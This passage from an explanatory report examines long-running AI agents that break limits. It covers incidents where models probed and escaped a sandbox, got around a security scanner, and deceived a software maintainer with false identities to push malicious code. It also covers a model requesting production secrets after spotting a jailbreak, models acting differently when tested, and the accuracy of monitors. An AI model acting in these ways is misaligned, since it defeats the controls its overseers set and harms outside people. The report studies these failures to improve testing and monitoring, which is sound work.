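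In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have blocked this. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and used it to publish its submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

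In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way around the scanner. It said what it was doing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so anyone reading the record would have noticed, but another model might not be so open.

OpenAI identifies gaps in both its evaluations and its controls. The evaluations were built for models that work for shorter periods, so they contained few opportunities for hour-long searches of this kind. The controls judged one action at a time, but actions that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

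The company then made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, having found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. This fits the SCARBench results.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

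To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity, but it gives no numbers. The test has two weaknesses. The safeguards were designed around the same incidents, and the model doesn't necessarily repeat its behaviour in a replay.

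The label "low severity" may also depend on luck. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. On a live web server, the same command could have taken the site down.

### Ten runs out of 122

OpenAI's report doesn't state how often the model misbehaved, but another case from the same month allows a rough calculation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks on which agents attempt security challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the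 volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. With p for this rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives 4.5% to 14%. But seven models took part, and AISI's counts allow a breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
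|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall 8% therefore depends on AISI's mix of models, and would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. The intervals are also too narrow, because their calculation treats the runs as independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

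These figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in deployment. To measure the most a model can do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous security work. Members of the public don't get the models in that configuration. The agents were also working on hard security challenges that required them to attack a system, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.

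Most of these conditions probably raised the rate, but the 8% figure can't be converted into a rate for an agent that repairs web servers. To estimate that, testers would have to run the agent on server repairs with its normal safeguards on. The AISI runs show that such behaviour is possible and can continue for days, as it did from 25 to 28 July.

It was also one of several such cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported AISI's findings in August alongside those of a second testing organisation, and noted that they added to a growing number of disclosures about leading models acting without authorisation. These incidents also came from security evaluations, so they are better evidence of how capable agents behave under pressure than of how they behave in office work.

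### Persistence and accidents

OpenAI and AISI both point to persistence as a cause. An agent that keeps going when stuck will do better on long tasks. The Terminal-Bench agent that gave up on building the Linux kernel scored zero, and several models in GSM-Agent failed mainly because they stopped searching. But an agent that persists also has more opportunities to try something it shouldn't.

Suppose a stuck agent keeps trying new approaches until it either solves the task within the rules or crosses a limit. Each approach has a 2% chance of solving the task and a 1% chance of crossing a limit. For a more capable agent, those chances might be 10% and 1%.

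| Agent | Solves it within the rules | Crosses a limit | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries 3 approaches | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| Tries 60 approaches | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| More capable, tries 60 approaches | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |

Persistence raises both the success rate and the violation rate about tenfold. If crossing the limit produces a result that passes the tests, a benchmark would record an improvement from 9% to 84%. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that standard success measures don't penalise an agent for taking unnecessary risks.

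In the last row, a more capable agent finds a legitimate solution sooner, so it spends less time trying other things. Ren and colleagues also note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm if someone misused them. The advantage in the last row disappears if capability raises the chance of crossing a limit as much as it raises the chance of finding a legitimate solution. For example, an agent that is better at finding faults in software will also find more of them in its own sandbox.

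Shen and colleagues give a more general version of the persistence argument. If an agent has at least a fixed chance of breaking a rule at every opportunity, it will almost certainly break it eventually, even if the opportunities aren't independent. This conclusion may not hold if the chance shrinks over time. If it starts at 1% and halves with each opportunity, the total chance of a violation never exceeds 2%. Whether a working agent's risk shrinks, stays level or grows has to be measured, and SCARBench suggests that it can grow as the history gets longer.

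The evidence for the persistence argument is mostly incidents. OpenAI's comparison of models in the training contest comes closest to an experiment, because earlier models faced the same obstacle and stopped. But the new model was probably also more skilled, so the difference could reflect its ability to find a weakness as well as its willingness to keep looking for one. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

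The evidence on accidents is more systematic, but it covers milder failures. In SCARBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot rules about three times as often as the leading models. On the Princeton reliability tracker, the most accurate agent also had the best safety score. But among the five leading models in SCARBench, GPT-5.5 had the highest violation rate with a long history and no reminder, although the differences are small and could be due to chance. The survey of 40 benchmarks also describes AgentMisalignment, a benchmark on which more capable agents were, on average, more likely to avoid oversight, resist shutdown or seek power.

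These findings are compatible if more capable agents cause fewer accidents but are better able to commit deliberate violations. Total risk could then rise or fall as capability increases, depending on the task and the agent's access. A useful experiment would give one model the same set of tasks, some of them impossible, under different limits on the number of attempts. This would vary persistence while keeping skill constant.

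### When a model can tell it is being tested

All of these rates come from tests or from closely watched use. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, the measured rate will be wrong. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises, a its violation rate in those and b its rate when it believes the situation is real. Then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and breaks a rule in 1% of those but in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, its measured violation rate would be 2.8%, while its rate in real use would be 10%. Running more tests wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise.

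The error can also go the other way, because a model that thinks a security challenge is a game may do things it would not do to real people. AISI's agents sent messages to real people, but AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agents thought everything was part of the simulation, the runs may overstate how likely they are to do such things elsewhere.

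A model's beliefs about safeguards may also affect how it behaves. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude correctly identified a jailbreak and listed reasons not to go along with it. It then requested four sets of production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. A filter did block the requests in that run, but they would have succeeded in the runs without one. Across all six models, blocking forbidden calls did not detectably change how often the models attempted them, though the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

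### Using a second model to check the work

If benchmark scores can't predict how an agent will behave, a second model could check what it does. R-Judge tests how well models can do this by having them judge 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, more capable models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between R-Judge accuracy and MMLU scores.

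Once the researchers controlled for capability, they found no reliable link between models' R-Judge scores and how those models behaved when they acted themselves, so R-Judge is useful for choosing a reviewer but not an agent. SafePro, a benchmark of professional tasks described in the survey, showed the same gap, with models taking actions they could identify as unsafe.

Even a good reviewer would flag mostly harmless runs where violations are rare. About 53% of R-Judge's records are unsafe. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of the 18 models, catches about 84% of the unsafe records and wrongly flags 14% of the safe ones. At those rates, if only 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs were unsafe, DeepSeek-V3 would flag about eight of them along with 139 harmless ones. A person would have to read all 147 flagged records to find those eight, and would still miss the other two.

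Long runs make harm harder to detect. *TRACE* (2026) argues that the evidence is often spread across a whole run and not visible in any single turn, so a reviewer that reads only the last few actions will miss it. A reviewer that reads everything has to find the harmful step among hundreds. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), no earlier benchmark had measured whether any model can do this in long, realistic records.

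The timing of the review matters as much as its accuracy. A reviewer that reads the record after the agent has finished can't bring back a deleted database or recall an email. In the AISI case, general security monitoring raised the alarm on the last of the four days. The software maintainer saw only finished work but still prevented the harm, because the project couldn't use the code without the maintainer's approval. Reviewing finished work is therefore enough if nothing takes effect before the review, which is usually true of code changes but not of commands on a live server.

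Actions that take effect immediately have to be checked before they run. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict where a run is heading and then judge whether it is safe, instead of judging only what has already happened. On four benchmarks, it improved protection by an average of 15.9 percentage points over other guard models and let agents complete 5.1 points more of their harmless tasks. The researchers were testing their own system, and a forecast can miss an unsafe run or flag a safe one. Each false alarm interrupts the work, which is why OpenAI has continued to adjust its monitor since restoring access.

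### What testers and developers now ask for

OpenAI and AISI have both changed their conditions for long agent runs. OpenAI restored only limited internal access to its long-running model, with monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw it. It now wants evaluations to last as long as the runs people will actually start. It also treats early use as part of the testing, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

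AISI's new requirements concern its own evaluations, but most would apply to other long runs:

- Someone has to justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what the agent can reach.
- A monitor has to watch the run while it is going on and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- The designers have to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance how far it could go. Containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay inside.
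- Someone has to check that the task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

The two organisations set these rules for themselves. Neither report gives a violation rate below which an agent could run without a monitor, or a benchmark score that would justify giving it more freedom. The server's owner could take equivalent precautions by restricting the agent's account to the folders and services it needs, keeping backups it can't delete, repeating the important rules with each job, and requiring approval for anything that can't be undone.
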